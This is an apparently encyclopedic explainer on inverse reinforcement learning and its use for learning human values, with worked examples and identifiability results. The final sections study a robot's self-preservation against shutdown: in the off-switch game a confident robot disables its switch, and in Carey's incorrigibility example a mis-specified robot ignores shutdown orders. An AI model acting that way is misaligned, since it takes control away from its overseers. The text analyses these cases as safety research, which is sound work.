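# Inverse reinforcement learning as a route to learning human values

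## Russell's 1998 question and the first algorithms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the goals of a person, animal or machine from its behaviour. A researcher records the behaviour, supplies a model of the agent's surroundings, and looks for goals that would make the behaviour sensible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000. Engineers have since used IRL to teach a helicopter difficult manoeuvres and to predict taxi drivers' routes. Russell later proposed that machines could learn what people value in much the same way, but critics have doubted ever since that behaviour provides enough information to do so.

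The name comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine learns from experience how to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is just a number. The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. For example, a cat might move between two rooms, A and B. The rooms are the states, and going to A or going to B are the actions. Transition probabilities give the chance that each action, taken in each state, leads to each next state, since a door might stick and keep the cat where it is. A reward function gives each state a number. A discount factor, written γ and smaller than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth nine-tenths of the same reward now. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward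 from starting there and following the policy.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most reward. Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, a three-page extended abstract for a conference on learning theory. The task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, the sensory inputs it received and a model of its environment.

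Russell's motives were partly scientific. As Arora and Doshi (2018) recount in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, he suggested that IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards nobody can observe directly. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples from the early work. There was also a practical motive, since it is often easier to show a machine a task than to write down what counts as doing it well. A reward function inferred from the demonstration should also transfer to new conditions better than a copied policy. If the floor becomes slippery, for example, the same movements may fail even though the goal has not changed.

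The abstract of Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, names two uses for IRL: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Making AI systems share human values was not yet a declared aim. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a 2026 retrospective by a former intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, dates the idea of IRL as an alignment technique to the early and mid 2010s.

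### Which rewards fit an observed policy

Ng and Russell started with the easiest version of the problem, in which the observer knows the agent's entire policy and the transition probabilities, and assumes that the policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) derives in a few lines exactly which reward functions are consistent with these conditions.

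Relabel the actions so that the one the agent takes is called $a_1$ in every state. Write $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, with one row for each current state, and $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state. The value of each state under the observed policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

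where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1.

A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it, followed by a return to it, would gain anything. The agent collects the reward of its current state whichever action it takes, so that term cancels from the comparison, and only the next state matters. The observed action must therefore lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to: $P_{a_1}V \geq P_a V$, in every state. Putting in the expression for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

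$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

Everything in front of $R$ is known, so this is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. The observed policy is optimal exactly when $R$ satisfies all of them.

Too many rewards satisfy the condition. If $R = 0$, the left side is zero whatever the agent did, and every policy is optimal. Every policy is also optimal for any reward that is the same in all states. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing this ambiguity first, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the observation to Russell's 1998 abstract. Later theory has worked out in detail how much ambiguity remains.

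Ng and Russell's response was to choose among the survivors by rule. Their abstract calls the rules "natural heuristics", and there are two. The first prefers rewards under which the observed action beats the next-best action by as much as possible, summed over all states. The second prefers small rewards, and in particular rewards that are zero in most states, on the view that a simple explanation is better than a complicated one. Together they give the programme

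$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_s \min_{a \neq a_1} \big[(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s))(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the condition above and to a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of any reward. Here $P_a(s)$ is the row of $P_a$ for state $s$, and λ sets the price of large rewards. The limit is there because doubling every reward doubles the margin, and without a ceiling the answer could run off to infinity. A computer can solve this efficiently as a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation in which everything is linear.

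Back to the cat. From either room it can go to A or to B, the doors always work, γ is 0.9, and it always chooses B. Once in B it stays, collecting $R_B$ at every step, so $V_B = R_B/(1 - 0.9) = 10R_B$. From A it collects $R_A$ once and then moves to B, so $V_A = R_A + 9R_B$. The condition requires $V_B \geq V_A$, which comes down to

$$R_B \geq R_A.$$

That is all an observer learns from complete knowledge of the cat's policy: B is at least as good as A. The programme nevertheless returns a definite answer. The margin is $R_B - R_A$ in each of the two rooms, so with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 it maximises $2(R_B - R_A) - \lambda(|R_A| + |R_B|)$. For any λ below 2 the solution is $R_A = -1$, $R_B = 1$. For any λ above 2 the penalty outweighs the margin and the solution is zero in both rooms, the useless reward again. (Zhu and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind exists in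 general.)

The reward (−1, 1) describes a cat that finds room A as bad as the scale allows. But (0.9, 1) fits the behaviour equally well, and describes a cat that likes both rooms and slightly prefers B. Suppose room B is shut and a hallway worth 0 is opened. The first cat would sit in the hallway and the second would sit in A, and the observed behaviour gives no reason to favour either prediction. The rule about margins selected (−1, 1), but that rule is only a convenient way to get a unique answer, so its choice isn't evidence of what the cat likes.

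### Larger problems and the first tests

A table with one reward per state works only when there are few states. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats three cases, of which the tabulated one is the first. In the second, the observer still knows the whole policy but the number of states may be infinite, as when a state includes a position and a speed. The reward then has to be a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state that somebody has chosen in advance:

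$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

The only unknowns are now the $k$ weights, but there are now too many inequalities to write out. The algorithm therefore checks a sample of them, as Parr (2024) explains in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University. The algorithm also penalises violations instead of forbidding them, because the policy may not be exactly optimal under any combination of the chosen features.

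In the third case, the realistic one for human data, the observer has only some recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states the agent passed through. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, describes the procedure, which begins with a random policy for comparison. A linear programme then finds weights under which the recorded behaviour scores better than the comparison policy, and ordinary reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights. That policy joins the comparison set for the next round. According to Parr, this algorithm "was not very practical/efficient" but was an important first step.

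The original tests were small. Shaz-5's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation, repeats two of them. In the first, an agent travels from the lower-left corner of a 5 × 5 grid to the upper-right, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The reimplementation recovered a reward close to the true one in this test. The second is the mountain-car task, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

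Zhu and colleagues ran the linear programme on a 16 × 16 grid with modern software in 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same pattern, and a random reward would score around 0), and the best policy for it agreed with the true optimal policy in 94% of states. These are good results, but the test had favourable conditions that nobody has when learning from a human. The demonstrator was optimal, and the observer had its complete policy and the exact transition probabilities.

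### Matching the expert without finding the reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) sought a policy that did as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, without trying to recover the right reward. Their example was motorway driving, in which a driver balances following distance, speed, choice of lane and nearness to the kerb. Both of them could drive, but neither believed he could write down how much weight each factor should get.

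They again assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Define the feature expectations of a policy π as the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to accumulate:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, the dot product of the weights and the feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every possible $w$, including the unknown true one. If their feature expectations differ by at most ε and the weights are bounded in size by 1, their values differ by at most ε. So the learner can try to match feature expectations without finding the true weights.

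In each round, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. A person can then pick a policy from the collection, or the algorithm can mix several by drawing one at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds. They also stated that it may never recover the expert's reward function.

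They first tested the algorithm on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 blocks, a few of which gave a reward. It came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. Then one of the two drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style he avoided collisions and preferred the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left, and in the "nasty" style he hit as many cars as possible. Judging by eye, they found that the algorithm reproduced all five styles.

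Unusually, the weights the algorithm found along the way can be compared with what each driver was known to be trying to do. The weight on collisions was correctly negative for the nice driver (−0.077) and positive for the nasty one (+0.234). But the nice driver's weights for the left and middle lanes were 0.0077 and 0.0078, so a stated preference between the two had almost disappeared. The driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars got a small positive weight on hitting them. Abbeel and Ng said that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but that their theory guaranteed nothing about them.

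Arora and Doshi recommend a similar standard for judging IRL in general. They would use the true reward to score the policy that the learned reward produces, then measure how much value it loses compared with the expert's policy. This is a sensible measure in a simulation, but it can't show whether a machine has understood a real person, whose true reward is unknown.

Matching is also limited because a learner that copies a mediocre expert's totals will be mediocre. In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published a version that could do better than its teacher. It relied on an assumption, not learned from the demonstrations, that more of every feature was better.

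### Allowing for mistakes

All the exact conditions above fail when the agent makes a mistake. Zhu and colleagues point out that if an animal in an experiment pursues several subgoals in turn, its recorded actions can contradict one another, and the linear programme will probably return zero reward everywhere. One remedy is to allow violations but penalise them. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a version of IRL in which the expert's action should beat each alternative by one unit, and every shortfall adds to a penalty.

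The repair that caught on was to model the mistakes. Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that an agent picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q(s,b))}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. β measures how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. In between, it makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability of finding a particle at each energy level.

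Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used this assumption in Bayesian IRL, published in 2007. Their method starts with a prior, which is the probability of each candidate reward function before any evidence, and raises or lowers that probability according to how likely the reward function makes each observed action. The method produces a probability for each reward function instead of a single answer, and an occasional mistake by the expert no longer rules out the true reward function.

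In the cat example, the frequency of errors now indicates how strongly the cat prefers B. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational cat picks B about 86% of the time under the reward (−1, 1), where going to B is worth 1.8 more than going to A. Under (0.9, 1), the gap is only 0.09 and the cat picks B about 52% of the time. Under zero reward, it picks B 50% of the time. The chance that it picks B ten times in a row is about 22% under the first reward, 0.15% under the second and 0.1% under the third. Observing such a run would therefore favour (−1, 1) over (0.9, 1) by roughly 140 to 1. It would also count against the zero reward, which no observation could exclude before.

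But this depends entirely on β. A cat with the reward (0.9, 1) and β = 20 also picks B 86% of the time. It has a weak preference and acts on it carefully, while the other cat has a strong preference and is careless. Watching them choose between these two rooms could never distinguish them, no matter how many times they chose. The formula also treats mistakes as random noise around the best choice, so it can't represent people who err in the same direction every time.

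Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula from another direction. Many patterns of behaviour can share the feature totals that Abbeel and Ng matched. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the totals themselves. Where actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a whole trajectory τ is then

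$$P(\tau) \propto \exp(R(\tau)),$$

with $R(\tau)$ the total reward along it. Two equally good routes are equally likely, and a route one unit worse is about 2.7 times less likely. Fitting the weights is simple in principle. If the demonstrations contain more of some feature than the model predicts, raise its weight; if they contain less, lower it; stop when the two agree.

They tried it on noisy GPS records from real drivers, using a road network with hundreds of thousands of states, far larger than a 5 × 5 grid. From about twenty features of the roads, the method estimated which kinds of route the drivers preferred. It could also infer a driver's probable destination from the first part of a trip. The test showed that IRL could cope with imperfect people in an ordinary setting, but it is less clear that the method had found their preferences. A driver who avoids a tunnel because he hates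 tunnels and one who has never heard of it produce the same GPS record, and a model that predicted both perfectly would attribute the same dislike to both.

When chance affects the outcome of actions, the formula for whole trajectories needs a correction because it treats good luck as if the agent had chosen it. The corrected version, maximum causal entropy IRL, assumes the agent chooses each action without knowing how later chance events will turn out. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

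## What rational behaviour leaves undetermined

Real people often repeat the same mistakes. But even if a person chose perfectly, or erred only in the random way that Boltzmann rationality allows, their behaviour would fit many reward functions, and an observer who knew their entire policy couldn't tell which one was right. Some differences between those functions don't matter, but others would lead a machine to do the wrong thing as soon as circumstances changed.

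In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated these cases. What they call representational unidentifiability comes from the choice of units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, does not change how a perfectly rational agent behaves in any environment built from those states. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, describe the same preferences. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial and remove it by rescaling so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. They also class the constant reward as representational unidentifiability, since no experiment can rule it out.

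Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards produce the same behaviour in the observed environment but would produce different behaviour in another. In their example, an agent on a grid takes the shortest route to a square x from wherever it starts. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may also have a small reward, which the agent collects whenever y lies on a shortest route to x. The two rewards produce the same behaviour until someone moves the walls. If the agent then settles at y, 4 steps away, when x is 11 steps away, a discount factor of 0.8 implies that y is worth at least $0.8^7$, or about a fifth, of what x is worth.

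An experimenter who has complete control over the environment can eliminate this kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

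Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic, and they also tested a weaker experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 1,300 versions of IRL that used a single maze, and even in the best one the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. A further difficulty with people is that the worst state may be one that nobody should have to risk, even as one possible outcome of a gamble.

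### What noisy choices add

A Boltzmann-rational agent's errors give away more about its preferences than perfect choices would, and Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much an observer can learn from them. Their agent receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, which makes Boltzmann choice the optimal policy. Let the reward $r(s,a)$ depend on both the state and the action, and set β to 1. The agent's policy is then

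$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma E[V(s')].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, including future bonuses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma E[V(s')].$$

The observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities but not $V$. Cao and colleagues proved that replacing $V$ in the formula with any function $v$, which can assign any number to each state, gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The $k$ probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent constraints, and $n$ numbers remain free.

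Suppose the earlier cat, which chose B about 86% of the time, moves by pushing a door marked A or a door marked B. If $v$ is 0 for both rooms, the formula gives a reward of −0.15 for pushing door B and −1.95 for pushing door A, in either room. This cat doesn't care which room it is in, but it dislikes door A. If $v$ is 0 for room A and 2 for room B, the reward depends only on the room the cat is in. It is −1.95 in room A and 0.05 in room B, which is the earlier reward (−1, 1) with 0.95 subtracted from both rooms. This cat dislikes room A rather than the door, but it makes the same choices as the first cat, with the same frequencies.

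An observer could tell a cat that dislikes room A from one that dislikes door A by swapping the rooms behind the doors. Only the first would then change doors. Changing the cats' patience would also work. With γ = 0, a cat that cares only about rooms would push doors at random, because it gets the reward for its current room whatever it does next. A cat that dislikes door A would still avoid it.

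Cao and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Take two environments with the same states and actions, and write $E$ and $\tilde{E}$ for expectations under their transition probabilities. They are "value-distinguishing" if

$$w(s) - \gamma E[w(s')] = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde{\gamma}\tilde{E}[\tilde{w}(s')] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

can hold only when $w$ or $\tilde{w}$ is the same in all states. Roughly, any change to the reward that is undetectable in one environment must be detectable in the other, unless it just adds a constant. When the condition holds, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

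Two different discount factors are always enough in a special case they treat, where the state responds linearly to the action and the reward is quadratic, but their abstract gives the impression that this is true in general. For problems with finitely many states, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) found the exact requirement in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For any quantity that varies between states, there must be a state where the choice of action changes that quantity's expected next value. The two-room world meets this requirement.

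In a simulation with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to the policy of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted reward led to almost exactly the same policy but was far from the true reward. When they added the policy of a second agent that had the same reward but a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. It would be much harder to find two people who have identical values and differ only in patience, by a known amount.

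Sometimes no number of environments is enough to determine an agent's reward function. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any problem with an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. If 5 were added to every reward on sunny days, a person would behave as before, since nothing they do brings more sun. So behaviour alone can't show how much people care about things they have never been able to influence, some of which a machine might be able to influence.

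### When the options change

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) showed that undetectable reward changes have only two sources when a Boltzmann-rational agent acts over a fixed number of steps, even in problems with infinitely many states. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number to each state. At each step, it adds the current state's number to the reward and subtracts the expected number for the next state. This changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, so none becomes more attractive. The other is any change to the reward for situations that the agent never reaches.

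More data doesn't help with either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also showed that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, but only after the undetectable directions are removed. More trajectories don't reduce the error along those directions.

Both sources of ambiguity are harmless while nothing changes. Shaping stops being harmless when the transition probabilities change, because the deposits no longer cancel, which is why the two cats differed after the doors were swapped. Situations the agent never reached start to matter when they become reachable. For example, the earlier rewards (−1, 1) and (0.9, 1) gave different predictions once a hallway worth 0 replaced room B. Amin and Singh's method would treat these as the same reward on the two rooms alone, since both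 rescale to (0, 1). The predictions differ only because the hallway did not get the same rescaling. Identifying a reward "up to a constant" is therefore safe only if the list of states is complete, and a machine that can do things nobody could do before will keep reaching states that were not on the list.

Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) represent each human value as a separate reward and a person's value system as a set of weights on those rewards. One of their two simulations, Roadworld, is about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's, and they report that correlations among the values made the weights harder to learn. For example, if every minute of driving burns 0.1 litres of fuel, a driver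 who loses 1 point per minute and doesn't care about fuel will choose the same routes as one who loses 10 points per litre and doesn't care about time. If both switched to electric cars, only the first would still have a reason to choose faster routes.

### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two fields and show that their mathematics is closely related. Researchers in both fields infer rewards from sequences of choices in an MDP and commonly use the Boltzmann formula for the probability of each choice.

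They differ on where the randomness comes from. In the economists' models, a person chooses the best option given everything they know, but the researcher sees only part of that information, so the choices look random even though each one was correct. On this reading, the cat that goes to room A 14% of the time isn't making mistakes; perhaps there was sun on the floor on those days. The choice data alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right, but a machine that treated the visits as mistakes might try to prevent them.

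Economists also had an early reason to worry about identification. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when governments change policy, so patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. To forecast those effects, economists need to know the preferences behind the behaviour. Rawat and Rust's example is a 2022 study of the Danish car market by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little for anyone to infer the effect of a cut directly from past data. The researchers estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced emissions.

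In the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Ambiguity probably did little harm in this easier task, because the system gives advice about much the same roads where drivers had made their choices.

A forecast doesn't strictly require the reward to be fully identified. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two observed agents will produce an optimal policy in a third environment, even if the true reward remains unknown. The remaining candidate rewards must imply the same behaviour in the new environment. For example, a learner that doesn't know how much a person enjoys sunshine can still plan that person's journeys, provided that the journeys don't affect the weather. Applying this to human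 values is difficult because somebody has to know in advance what the new environment will be like.

### Reducing the ambiguity

A learner can try to reduce the ambiguity by observing more varied situations. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) proposed learning from many tasks for this reason in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that if the person and the machine only ever work on one task, the ambiguity remains even when the person helps the machine learn.

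Choosing the situations deliberately also helps. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, studied games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, as when rangers set a patrol and poachers react to it. They proved that in some games a leader who only watches responses to one fixed strategy can't reliably get close to the best strategy, even with unlimited observations. Their algorithm picks strategies to draw out informative responses, and the leader's shortfall then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ interactions.

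Asking someone questions is easier than changing their environment, but the questions have to be about something new. An observer who already knows the person's policy learns nothing by asking "What would you do in room A?" but can learn something by asking "Would you rather have room A or the hallway?" Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use this kind of information, in the form of comparisons between whole trajectories. The reliability of the answers depends on how well people can judge situations they have never been in.

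Finally, a learner can keep every reward that fits. Amin and Singh do this when they select experiments. Each observed policy rules out some rewards, and their algorithm picks the next environment to shrink the remaining set as much as possible in the worst case. A machine that acted only when one action was best under every remaining reward might hardly ever act, but the differences between the rewards show where it needs more information. A machine that had kept every reward with $R_B \geq R_A$ would find that they differ about the hallway, and could let the cat choose before shutting it in.

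## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and Russell's programme

The learners that Ng and Russell described in 2000 watched an expert, settled on a reward function and optimised it, so they had no reason to ask people questions. During the 2010s, Russell proposed making AI safe by designing machines that stay unsure of what people want and keep learning from them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works for chess, but elsewhere people can rarely write down everything they care about. He gives the example of software that selects social media posts to maximise clicks, which can get more clicks by changing users so that their clicking is easier to predict. He also expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to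 gather resources and resist interference, since both would help it succeed.

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles. The machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain about what they are. Its evidence about them should ultimately come from human behaviour. The third principle depends on IRL, but the second departs further from earlier practice. A machine that can learn nothing more about its reward can replace all the possible reward functions with their average and behave exactly as before, so AI researchers had mostly ignored this kind of uncertainty. The shortcut fails when more evidence may arrive, because the machine can then do better by waiting or asking.

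### Making the human a player

Before the book, Russell co-wrote the paper that set out the mathematics, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It identifies two flaws in the simple plan of letting a robot learn a person's reward function and act on it. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning will learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, so that it fetches coffee for them.

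The second flaw is harder to fix. Standard IRL assumes that the person acts as if alone, so it doesn't model the person teaching or the robot asking questions. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. A better teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats learning human values as a game, which Russell now calls an assistance game. At each step, the human and the robot both observe the state $s$ and choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, which together determine the probability of each next state. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The parameter $\theta$ represents the human's preferences and is known only to the human, though both players know the prior probability of each possible value. Because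 they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

Games with two players and private information are usually extremely hard to solve, since each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. CIRL is much simpler because the only private information is θ. The game can be recast as a problem for a single coordinator who sees everything except θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make coffee if you want coffee, otherwise sit down". The hidden state of the coordinator's problem is a pair made of a world state and a value of θ. If $S$ is the set of world states and Θ the set of possible preferences, there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ such pairs, or 2,000 for 100 world states and 20 possible preferences. Hadfield-Menell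 and colleagues proved that the coordinator can achieve as much reward as any pair of policies in the original game. It also follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ, so the robot can discard the rest of the history.

The smaller problem can still be very hard. If the human has five possible actions, the coordinator must choose among $5^{20}$ rules, or about 95 trillion, at every step. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, using a coordinator also assumes that someone can program both players, which is impossible when one is a person.

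### Why experts should sometimes do worse

In their worked example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. An "expert" in the IRL sense maximises the immediate reward and makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average estimate of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each.

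| Human makes | Human's part of the reward | Robot then makes | Robot's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.08 overall. The same comparison gives the whole range of θ in which this is worth doing. One of each always leads to a total of 51. Two staples lead to $92(1-\theta)$ and two paperclips to $92\theta$. One of each is therefore best when

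$$51 \geq 92(1-\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad 51 \geq 92\theta, \quad \text{so} \quad \tfrac{41}{92} \leq \theta \leq \tfrac{51}{92},$$

or roughly from 0.45 to 0.55. The expert would make one of each only at exactly 0.5. So even when a robot expects expert behaviour, expert behaviour may not be the best way to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human steered the robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot used maximum-entropy IRL to infer the reward. It then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a known point. An expert human simply maximised reward. A teaching human chose the path τ that maximised

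$$\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta - \eta\, \|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2,$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the path's feature totals, $\phi_\theta$ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ, and η sets how much reward to give up for clarity. In one illustrated case the expert went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, while the teacher visited both valuable areas.

Across 500 sampled reward functions, teaching beat expert demonstration on every measure: the accuracy of the inferred weights, the accuracy of the behaviour predicted from them, and the robot's regret, meaning the value it lost by not knowing the true reward. The robot learned best from a teacher when it expected moderately noisy behaviour, because if it expected perfection, too many reward functions led to the same path for it to tell them apart. But the teacher in these tests was a program that knew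 how the robot would interpret each path, which a human teacher would have to guess.

### The off-switch game

The best-known safety argument for this approach concerns a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to do so because, as Russell puts it, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

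Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 to the human with equal chance, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off otherwise, so waiting is worth half of 10, or 5. In general, if $U$ is the value of the action, the advantage of waiting for a rational human is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0).$$

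This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the human has to be choosing for a reason. If the robot treated the switch as a random event, waiting could never beat the better of its other two options.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% confident that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. But if the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.4, and the robot does better by disabling the switch. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot could come to think of adults in the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot with too much uncertainty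 would defer so often that it would be of little use. In a later model, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), uncertainty is again necessary for the robot to keep the switch when the human is not fully rational.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, and others call the underlying difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it can from people, their objections give it no new information, so it has no further reason to obey them. One answer is that obedience no longer matters if the robot has learned the right preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer that people may still know some fact about the world that the robot lacks. Neither answer helps if the robot has become certain of something false.

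### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs a case of this kind. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. This gives 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing the robot could learn about θ would change its choice. It ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. The 5% of cases with both the error and θ = 1 reduce the expected total by 2.5, and no instructions from the human can make up for that loss.

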